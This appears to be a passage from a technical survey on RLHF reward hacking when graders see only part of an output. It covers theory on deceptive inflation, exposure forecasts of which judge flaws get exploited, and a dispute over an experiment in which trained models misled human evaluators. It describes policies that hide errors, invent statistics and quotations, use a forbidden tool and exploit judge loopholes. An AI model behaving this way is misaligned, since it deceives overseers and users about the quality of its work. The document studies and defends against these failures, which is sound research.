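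| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

At the highest penalty setting, the policy got many more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. A team that tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them and concluded that the penalty worked.

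Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction reduces the reward for one cue, training pushes the model further towards other cues that still raise its score. They argue that the length penalty in this case removed hedging, which the reward model already scored lower. The earlier tests by Fein and colleagues support part of this explanation. When they put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the right answer, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by an average of 27 points.

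The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only four points, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points (the 95% interval for final accuracy was 29% to 52%). The researchers didn't measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, and a strong penalty might reduce accuracy in other ways. They tested one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects, another possible substitute, didn't change significantly.

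They also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In the proof, changing only the starting policy produces all of these outcomes, while the answers, the reward model and the correction stay the same. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

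An auditor therefore has to look at what a policy produces under the corrected reward. The auditor can do this with a short training run or, with less compute, by choosing the highest-scoring of many answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing the results under the original and corrected rewards, starting from at least two different policies. The comparison should cover length, stated confidence, agreement with the user, and a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model.

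## Predict what training will do with the part the grader cannot see

An auditor who knows what a grader misses can predict some of the effects before training starts. Lang and colleagues worked out which policies score highest when an evaluator sees only part of what happened. A real training run starts from an existing model and may never reach those policies, so the auditor also needs to estimate how often the model already produces each bad behaviour and how often the grader rewards it.

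### Rewarding what looks good

In this theory, an agent's actions produce a full history s with a true value G(s). The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief about which histories could lie behind it. The evaluator's score is the average true value under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over all histories s′ and B is the probability that the evaluator gives to each one. This is a more detailed version of reward(y) = g(v(y)). The observation O corresponds to the view v, and the evaluator's belief explains where the scoring rule g comes from.

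Evaluators compare pairs of observations and choose according to the usual formula for reward models, with G_obs as the score. Given enough comparisons, an ordinary reward model learns G_obs up to a constant. Training then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, but the developers want the one with the highest average G, written J.

Suppose an agent hits an error while installing software. A successful installation is worth +1 and a failed one −1. The evaluator reads an empty log as a success with probability 0.7, so a hidden error looks worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The agent could also repair the installation, but the delay to the user subtracts 0.8.

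| Response to the error | True value | Apparent value | Overestimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show it | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hide it | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Repair the installation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Repairing is best for the user, but hiding the error earns the most reward.

Even a well-informed evaluator can cause this. Suppose the starting policy succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and leaves an empty log after 35 successes and 15 failures. The evaluator's belief that 70% of empty logs come from successes is then exactly right. If the policy learns to hide all 50 failures, only 35 of the 85 empty logs (41%) come from successes, and an empty log is worth about −0.18 on average. A reward model trained on the old comparisons will still score it 0.4. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the evaluator always knows the current policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it, but they consider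 this unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error for each history:

- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G);
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if both its average overestimation error and its J_obs are higher. A policy that hides the error meets this definition relative to one that repairs the installation. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

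The opposite problem can arise with a sceptical evaluator. Suppose the installation succeeds without printing anything, and the evaluator gives an empty log only a 0.3 probability of meaning success. The quiet success is worth 1 but looks worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the agent instead printed pages of detail, the time spent reading them would reduce the value to the user to 0.5. The success would also look worth 0.5, so training favours the long log.

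This is overjustification, because average underestimation error falls (here from 1.4 to 0) but so does the true value (from 1 to 0.5). With these numbers, the long log wins whenever the evaluator's trust in an empty log is below 0.75. The first evaluator's trust was 0.7, so that evaluator would reward both hidden failures and needless logging.

The main theorem assumes that the same history always produces the same observation, that evaluators choose according to the formula with a fixed belief, that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons, and that training finds an optimal policy. If this policy is optimal for J_obs but not for J, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs.

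The proof is short. For any policy,

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻.

The trained policy looks better than the reference policy but is worse, so J_obs exceeds J by more than it does for the reference policy. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality in which J_obs − J must grow by at least as much as true value falls. In the installation example, J_obs − J grows by 1.4 and true value falls by 1.2.

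This step of the proof doesn't depend on the evaluator's beliefs, so it also holds for an LLM judge if the judge's scores and the true values are on the same scale. But the theorem doesn't give the size of either error, and an overestimated policy isn't necessarily bad. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the best available policy also looks better than it is.

Real evaluators' beliefs are more complicated than the theory assumes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's capabilities affected preferences, so two people with different beliefs could score the same log differently. *RLHS* (2025) argues that similar problems arise when evaluators have to predict an outcome, and proposes asking for their feedback after they have experienced it.

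### When no level of trust works

More sceptical evaluators don't necessarily solve the problem. In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's computing software. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the failure. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator assigns some probability to a hidden failure and the rest to the agent never having tried.

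An evaluator who is 80% sure of a hidden failure still rewards hiding it. The expected penalty for a log that shows no failure is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points, slightly less than the 5 points for a visible failure. Hiding a failure brings a larger expected penalty than showing it only when the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

High suspicion can also make training favour the wrong policy. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a total of 1 point. But stopping also leaves a log that doesn't mention CUDA, and a grader with 90% suspicion values that log at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Attempting the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the grader values it correctly, so training favours the attempt. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes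 ordinary RLHF choose the best policy.

In the paper's second example, the agent installs Python and can then try installing NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging reports only errors, so a silent log could mean a success or no attempt. If the installation works half the time, an evaluator who trusts that silence means success teaches the agent to skip it and still get credit. A sceptical evaluator teaches it to install NumPy with a long log that the user doesn't want. The switch happens at 30% trust, and neither evaluator teaches the best policy, which is to install NumPy with normal logging.

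### When developers can correct for a known limit

The standard method treats feedback as if evaluators had seen everything. Lang and colleagues tested a corrected method that is given exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation. They tested it with a simulated evaluator on the two small installation problems, not on a language model.

| Problem | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Best policy | Ordinary method | Corrected method |
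|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, works 50% of the time | 50% hidden failure | Install, log normally | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, works 10% of the time | 90% hidden failure | Stop after the drivers | Install, log normally | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, works 50% of the time | 90% success | Install quietly | Skip NumPy | Install quietly |
| NumPy, works 50% of the time | 10% success | Install quietly | Install with a long log | Install quietly |

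The correction found the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first because different sets of values can produce the same feedback. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the evaluator considers these two possibilities equally likely, adding 100 points to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other doesn't change any of the evaluator's comparisons. A learner could therefore settle on values that favour switching off the messages, and more feedback of the same kind would never correct those values.

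Lang and colleagues call this the ambiguity and describe it exactly. Let B be the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs and Γ the matrix that turns rewards for single states into values for whole histories. The ambiguity is

ker B ∩ im Γ,

the set of changes to the values that average to zero under the evaluator's belief after every observation and that some reward function could produce. If only the zero change qualifies, the feedback determines the true values up to a constant.

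The NumPy problem is not ambiguous, because other logs supply the missing information. Feedback on the unambiguous logs fixes the value of stopping after Python at 1. If the evaluator thinks a silent log means success with probability 0.9 and scores it 5.5, a success with a silent log must be worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9 = 6. The second CUDA case is still ambiguous, and the researchers attribute the correct result there to luck.

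They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the learned values, although the multiplier can be large. Developers would still have to find out what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it unrealistic that people form probabilities over whole histories, so they model beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to express every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using large pretrained models to approximate these beliefs, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

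The correction requires the reward model to receive the material that the evaluator missed, because the learned reward depends on the full history. If the same 2,000-token cut applies to both, the reward model can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one, even if the evaluator's beliefs are known. A reward model that receives whole reports might learn the value of endings from feedback on short reports that the evaluator read in full, if endings matter in the same way in longer reports.

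### How far an omitted quality can fall

The theorem doesn't show how much damage training can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell address this for rewards that leave out some qualities entirely. They show that the omitted qualities sink to their minimum, as in the feed example. That minimum may be tolerable, so they also ask when optimising an incomplete reward will push a person's total well-being below any given level.

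This requires two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted quality must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds if:

- the benefits of the different qualities simply add up, and so do their costs;
- the benefit of each quality per unit of resources never rises as the quality increases, and eventually shrinks towards zero;
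- every further improvement uses at least some fixed minimum of resources.

An invented example shows why the minimum matters. Suppose the visible and hidden parts of a report share a fixed amount of effort, and shifting x units away from the hidden part changes the report's total value by

(1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^x).

The first term is the gain in the visible part and the second is the loss in the hidden part. If the hidden part can lose one unit of effort, the total falls by 1.1. If it can lose three, the total falls by 18.1, even though the visible part gains less than one point. A missing appendix does fairly limited damage, because readers can see that it isn't there. An agent that deletes files outside the grader's view can do much more.

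Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify ways to avoid the loss. If the agent can't change the omitted qualities, and the reward values the others as the person does, every increase in reward is a real improvement. The KL penalty is only a loose substitute for this because it doesn't directly protect hidden quality. People can also revise the reward regularly to cover the qualities that currently matter most per unit of resources. This works as long as the agent doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the revisions to keep up.

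An ungraded aspect of behaviour can change completely during training. When Li and colleagues trained three small models only for success at answering questions, their use of a forbidden tool that gave access to the answers rose from under 1% to almost 100%.

### Which flaw a run finds first

The theorems describe the end of successful optimisation. A finite run can reinforce only what the policy actually produces, so the behaviour with the highest apparent value may never appear. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple way to predict which flaw in an LLM judge a policy will exploit first. They call the predictor exposure:

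exposure = responses per training step × share with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

This is the number of rewards that a bad pattern can expect to earn per step at the start of training.

The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved maths problems, and its only reward was a judge's verdict. The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, including near-empty answers and bare claims to be correct. The untrained policy almost never produced these (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they mixed them into an earlier round of fine-tuning at rates between 0.3% and 4%. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps, with 256 responses per step. For each kind, they measured the share of test answers that used it and were wrong but accepted by the judge. They counted it as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

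Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in 6 of these runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often came first in 2.

Six further runs separated the two factors by adding only two patterns to the fine-tuning data. The table shows two of these runs.

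| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | Wrongly accepted | Exposure | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | C | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| 2 | D | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The judge accepted B more often than A, and the policy produced D more often than C, but the pattern with the higher exposure won both times. Exposure predicted the winner in all six runs. Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

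Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs another pattern took over later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. By then the first pattern filled most groups, so its acceptance rate had become the average that any other pattern had to beat.

### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, it occurred on hard problems and not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. (The two sets also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the entire gap.)

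GRPO's group advantage helps explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers and gives each accepted answer a reward of 1, its advantage is

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

(The 7 comes from using n − 1 in the standard deviation.) When the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. When it accepts six, each has an advantage of about 0.5. A wrongly accepted answer to a hard problem may be the only one rewarded in its group, and training then reinforces it about five times as strongly as if it were one of six.

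The judge also rejects some of the bad answers, and each rejection discourages the pattern. If the judge accepts a pattern at rate a, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

With a at 60%, the average advantage is +1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of all answers and about −0.1 when it accepts 64%. Training therefore reinforces the same flaw on hard problems and mildly discourages it on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues found that multiplying the average advantage by the pattern's frequency separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did. This was mainly because it correctly gave lower scores to patterns on easy problems.

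### A forecast for a truncated view

The theory helps an auditor decide which behaviours to look for, and the exposure experiments suggest how to estimate which of them training will reinforce. The forecast for a grader that sees only part of an output has seven steps.

1. List the bad behaviours that the limited view could reward and the good ones that it could make hard to recognise. Examples are a promise of a check that never comes, and a useful appendix that nobody grades.
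2. Collect examples of each behaviour and score them twice, once with the training grader and once with a grader that receives everything. A higher score from the training grader indicates a risk of deceptive inflation, and a lower one a risk of overjustification.
3. Find out whether hidden and visible work share a budget of tokens, time or effort, and how bad the hidden work could become.
4. Sample the starting policy several thousand times and count each behaviour. If it never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate is probably below 0.075%.
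5. Measure how often the grader passes outputs with each behaviour and how often it passes outputs in general. Do this separately for easy and hard tasks.
6. Calculate exposure and average advantage, and record the forecast before training begins.
7. Repeat the measurements during training, since a behaviour that is rare at the start can take over later.

The table applies this to the invented reports that a judge reads only up to token 2,000. It assumes 256 reports per step and a judge that passes 40% of them. All the rates are made up.

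| Feature of the report | Share of reports | Pass rate | Rewarded reports per step | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a later check that doesn't exist | 2% | 70% | 3.6 | +0.61 |
| Fills the first 2,000 tokens with confident findings and omits the method | 1% | 90% | 2.3 | +1.02 |
| Contains a fabricated table after token 2,000 | 10% | 40% | 10.2 | 0 |
| States the weaknesses of the data on the first page | 5% | 20% | 2.6 | −0.41 |

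The fabricated table has by far the highest exposure, but its average advantage is zero because the judge can't see it. Exposure counts the rewards of reports with the fabricated table but doesn't compare them with the rewards of reports with honest tables, which may be just as high. Training is more likely to reinforce the claim of a nonexistent check, because making that claim raises the pass rate. Its average advantage times its frequency is 0.012, slightly above the 0.010 for confident findings. The forecast is that training will also remove the frank statement about the data, which is useful.

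The fabricated table would become a concern if reports containing it started to pass more often than others. This could happen if the policy put the effort it saved by inventing the table into the opening. If these reports passed 46% of the time instead of 40%, their average advantage would be +0.12. Comparing the pass rates of reports with and without a hidden fault is therefore a simple test of whether the hidden and visible parts compete for effort.

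Whether training reinforces the announcement can depend on task difficulty. If the announcement passes 70% of the time on every kind of task, its average advantage is about +1.5 on hard tasks, where 15% of all reports pass, and −0.25 on easy tasks, where 80% pass. An average over all tasks could hide the positive advantage on hard ones.

Applying exposure to a truncated view is an inference, because Lyu and colleagues tested worthless answers that their judges received and wrongly accepted. The judges read only the marked final answer or, if there was none, the last 1,000 characters. But the exploits were inside that view, and no experiment measured what happened to material outside it. All the runs also used one small policy, with known patterns that the researchers had planted. A larger model could find patterns that aren't on the auditor's list, and one that reasons about its grader might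 not have to find them by chance.

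## A disputed case: graders that had not read the story

The best-documented case of a grader with missing evidence is a 2024 experiment in which language models learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers. Other researchers later examined the code and found that the reward model had never received the stories the questions were about, and that the policy had received only their openings. The two teams disagree about whether the result is a warning about RLHF or was caused by a faulty set-up.

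### The original experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who check their work, even if no developer intends it. They called this "U-Sophistry" (the U is for "unintended") and contrasted it with earlier experiments that had deliberately pushed models towards deception. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

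One of its two tasks used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) report in *QuALITY* that the texts average 5,159 tokens and that people who read them in full chose the right answer 93.5% of the time. When annotators had only 45 seconds per question to skim the text, most of them got about half of the questions wrong. Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer options to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose one and argue for it.

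The other task used APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems described in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021). APPS grades solutions by running them on test cases. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem, with an average of about 34 tests per problem.

They trained policies with PPO against three rewards:

- a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions;
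- a general reward model, trained on users' choices between chatbot answers on the website Chatbot Arena;
- for APPS, a program that gave a reward of 1 if the solution passed the two easiest tests.

The APPS reward imitated human checking. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

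People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the story. An average story takes roughly 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so the evaluators could check only parts of it. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

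| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain it, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. The pattern resembles deceptive inflation, since the outputs looked better without being better.

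The policies invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the evidence invented after training more convincing. In one example, the trained policy supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. One passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the original policy's attempt, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

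### What the code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and first reran the reading task with the general reward model. They reproduced the training result, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly.

Chandna and colleagues also noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues published already answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions. Chandna and colleagues searched the code for an explanation and found two gaps.

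The policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about 9% of the average length, although its underlying model, Llama 2, could accept 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o classified the information as insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. These figures are estimates, since GPT-4o picked the right answer for 95% of the training examples and 92% of the validation examples when given the full story.

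A policy that answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed the rest would score

0.136 + 0.864 × 0.5 = 56.8%.

This isn't a strict ceiling, because the questions contain clues. Pang and colleagues trained a model on only the questions and options, and it scored 43.3%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Still, the policy could gain little by answering correctly.

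The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but no part of the story, so they couldn't check any quotation. Because they received all of the policy's output, a trace that covered only the output would have found no problem with these graders.

The paper doesn't discuss either gap. Chandna and colleagues write that these elements "are not actually mentioned anywhere in the paper", which is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists the reward models' inputs and the story isn't among them. But the list also omits the story from the policy's input, even though the policy received the story's opening, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

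### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Most of the stories don't fit into Llama 2's context window, so the team switched to Llama 3.1, whose window holds 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering, whereas the original policy had stated its answer and then justified it.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. The new policy also favoured one letter less heavily. An appendix gives a larger rise in accuracy during training, from 36% to 70%, but part of that gain probably came from learning the format, because some early responses ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

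This run changed the model, the prompts and the access to the story at once. To separate their effects, the researchers ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and took the story away from the reward model.

| | Shortened story for the policy, none for the grader | Full story for both |
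|---|---|---|
| Old model and prompts | Accuracy about 52% → 50%, reward up | Not run |
| New model and prompts | Accuracy near chance, no reward hacking | Accuracy 49% → 72%, no reward hacking |

The bottom row is good evidence that missing context stops a policy from learning to answer correctly. With the same model and prompts, the policy answered almost three-quarters of the questions correctly with access to the story and did about as well as guessing without it. The comparison can't separate the effect of the policy reading the story from the effect of the grader reading it, because both gained access together.

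The left column is harder to reconcile with the researchers' summary, which attributes the reward hacking in simulation "entirely" to the two gaps in access. When the ablation restored both gaps, the hacking didn't return, so the gaps can't have been sufficient on their own. They might have caused it together with the old model or prompts. Filling the empty cell in the table would show whether the gaps were necessary, and running a long-context model with the old prompts could at least test the role of the prompts.

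Several other differences could explain the left column. Chandna and colleagues had to retune the learning rate and the KL penalty for the new model, and a stronger KL penalty can suppress reward hacking by itself. Their new prompts also describe a checker that searches the story for each quotation and marks it as verified or unverified, and instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. If the checker used the full story during the ablation, the grader still received some evidence about the story, which would make inventing quotations risky.

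### Accuracy is a poor test for misleading answers

Another problem with the ablation is that Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the reward rose while accuracy fell. A policy that has to guess between two options is already right only about half the time. Its accuracy has almost no room to fall, because consistently picking the wrong option takes as much information as consistently picking the right one.

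Suppose a policy picks a letter at random and supports it with an invented quotation. If training makes the quotations more persuasive, evaluators will accept more of its wrong answers, but its accuracy will stay at 50%. This is not reward hacking under the definition used in the ablation, but the policy has become more misleading by Wen and colleagues' measure, the share of wrong answers that people accept.

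The difference between the two cells on the left is also small. In the original set-up, accuracy fell by about two points. Each human evaluation used 250 questions, so the margin of error on a single accuracy figure is about six points. The ablation therefore doesn't show that misleading arguments disappeared. Testing that would have required evaluators, or at least a count of the invented quotations.

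### The original team's reply

Wen and colleagues replied within the version that Chandna and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because they were studying what happens to human evaluators when supervision is flawed. They hadn't prompted or fine-tuned the policy to deceive, and no reward explicitly favoured deception. They argued that "intentionality is a spectrum" and that a training process doesn't count as deliberately eliciting bad behaviour just because its reward is easy to exploit.

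They defended not showing graders the story as a simulation of real supervision, because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. Earlier experiments had also used judges who couldn't read the whole text. They defended shortening the stories by noting that truncation is common in popular training libraries, including trlx, the one they used, and that many companies lack the computing power for long inputs.

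The reward model was in a much worse position than a hurried person, although the argument about limited time has some merit. Wen and colleagues' own evaluators had access to the story for three minutes, long enough to search for a quotation. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier experiments also had help, such as software that verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer. A closer simulation would have given the reward model a few relevant passages, or a mark beside each quotation that appears in the story.

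Limited human attention also doesn't explain why the policy should read only 482 tokens. The task required a definite answer and an argument for it, so a policy that hadn't seen the relevant passage could not respond honestly.

Truncation happens by accident in real training pipelines, so the experiment is relevant to anyone who runs one. But that supports a narrower claim than the paper's, because the reading results describe RLHF with most of the evidence missing. We can infer little from them about a pipeline in which the policy and the grader can both read the source.

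### What nobody reran

The re-examination covered only the automatic measures for one of the three training set-ups. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so no one knows how often evaluators would accept wrong answers from the policy trained with full stories. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, though they expect the same problem there. Their expectation is reasonable, because that reward model never saw the stories, even during its own training.

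They also didn't retrain on APPS, where the dispute affects the result less. The grader ran each program, so it didn't need a story, and the paper openly described the two-test reward. A policy rewarded for passing two easy tests gains little from handling difficult cases, and evaluators who write two or three easy tests will often miss the failures.

The APPS code does have tight length limits, however. It allowed 384 tokens for the problem and 384 for the program, and it cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases. Chandna and colleagues suggest that these limits could have produced the tangled programs, either because the policy wrote densely to avoid running out of tokens or because it added complicated code to cover requirements that might have been in the missing text.

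Both suggestions are conjectures. The first is plausible because a program cut off halfway will usually fail its tests, and helper functions take up tokens. This effect would come from the output cap rather than from a limit on what the grader can read. But the reward also gave no credit for readability, which could explain the same change without any length limit. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect.

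A team could easily check the first suggestion by counting how many of the starting policy's programs come close to 384 tokens. If few do, the cap had little effect on the policy. If many do, the team could then retrain with a cap of, say, 1,500 tokens and see whether the helper functions reappear.

### Evidence from related experiments

In one earlier experiment, the model could read the whole story and only the judge couldn't. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to argue for an assigned answer to a QuALITY question, which was wrong half the time (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). The judge could read only the passages that the model quoted. After training, the judge sided with the model in 50% of cases, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

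Those two results together imply that the judge became more credulous. Let a be the rate at which the judge accepts right answers and w the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then

- the model's success rate is (a + w) / 2;
- the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − w) / 2.

If accuracy stays the same while the success rate rises by 14 points, a and w must both have risen by about 14 points. So the judge, which had not read the story, accepted more wrong answers even though the policy had read all of it. After training, the policy also quoted less of the story, although the decrease was barely significant.

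This suggests that training can produce more persuasive wrong answers even when the policy's story isn't shortened. It doesn't show what a policy would do if it could choose its own answer. A policy that knows the story might find the right answer easier to defend, in which case even a poorly informed judge would give it some incentive to answer correctly.

Letting the grader read the whole answer doesn't guarantee honest results either. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems against a weaker judge that read the question and the whole visible solution. The reward still rose while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became a worse guide to correctness. The judge could solve only about two-thirds of the problems, so it was probably limited by its ability to check the solutions.

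The newer model in the ablation might have been less prone to mislead, but newer models can still learn to do so. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors and rewarded them for changing a simulated juror's mind. Training increased their use of misaligned strategies, especially when the juror was hard to persuade. Those models were trained only to persuade, whereas a reward model for question answering is supposed to favour correct answers.

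### An experiment that would separate the causes

All of the QuALITY training runs in the dispute changed the policy's and the grader's access to the story together. Varying them independently would take four conditions. The last three columns of the table show whether, under each explanation, training should make people accept more wrong answers.

| Policy reads | Grader reads | The grader's gap is enough | The policy's gap is enough | Both gaps are needed |
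|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full story | Full story | No | No | No |
| Full story | No story | Yes | No | No |
| First 482 tokens | Full story | No | Yes | No |
| First 482 tokens | No story | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If acceptance of wrong answers rises in all four conditions, the main cause is something other than missing context, such as a grader that is easy to fool. If it rises in none of them, the original result probably depended on the old model, prompts or training settings. The team could then repeat the last condition with the prompt that asks for the answer before the reasoning.

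Every run should use the same long-context model, prompts, output cap and KL penalty, with the quotation checker switched off. Besides measuring accuracy and reward, the team should search the full story for each quotation to find the invented ones, record how often the policy repeats one letter, and have time-limited evaluators judge answers from before and after training. The comparison should use questions the policy got wrong both times, as in the original study.

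Three runs per condition would make 12 runs. Each of Chandna and colleagues' runs with full stories used eight Nvidia A100 processors for about three days, so the total would be at most about 6,900 processor-hours. Judging 250 answers from each trained policy, at three minutes per answer, would take 150 hours, as many as Wen and colleagues' entire human study. If 100 questions in each run are answered wrongly both before and after training, a condition's three runs would provide 300 comparisons, giving a margin of error of about 8 points on the rise in acceptance. The original rises on QuALITY were about 24 points. Conditions in which accuracy improves will have fewer wrong answers, so they will need more questions.

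The team could add a version that lets the policy reply that the text it received doesn't settle the question. A grader with the full story could reward that reply when it is true, but a grader without the story couldn't tell it from an excuse, and training might replace it with a confident guess.

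## Test whether the trained model has adapted to the grader

A policy has adapted to its grader's limits if different limits would have produced different behaviour. Careless endings alone don't prove this, because the model may have written them before training too. The least demanding tests need only saved outputs, and the most demanding need new training runs.

Suppose the invented report-writing policy from earlier now writes 6,000-token reports, the judge still reads only the first 2,000 tokens, and the team has saved reports from several points in training.

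### Regrade saved outputs

The team can start by regrading old outputs with a better-informed grader and plotting the proxy-gold gap over training. This gap is the training grader's score minus the better grader's score on the same outputs. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked it for models that answered medical and science questions. The training judge, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of test questions. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to use on every training answer.

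In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

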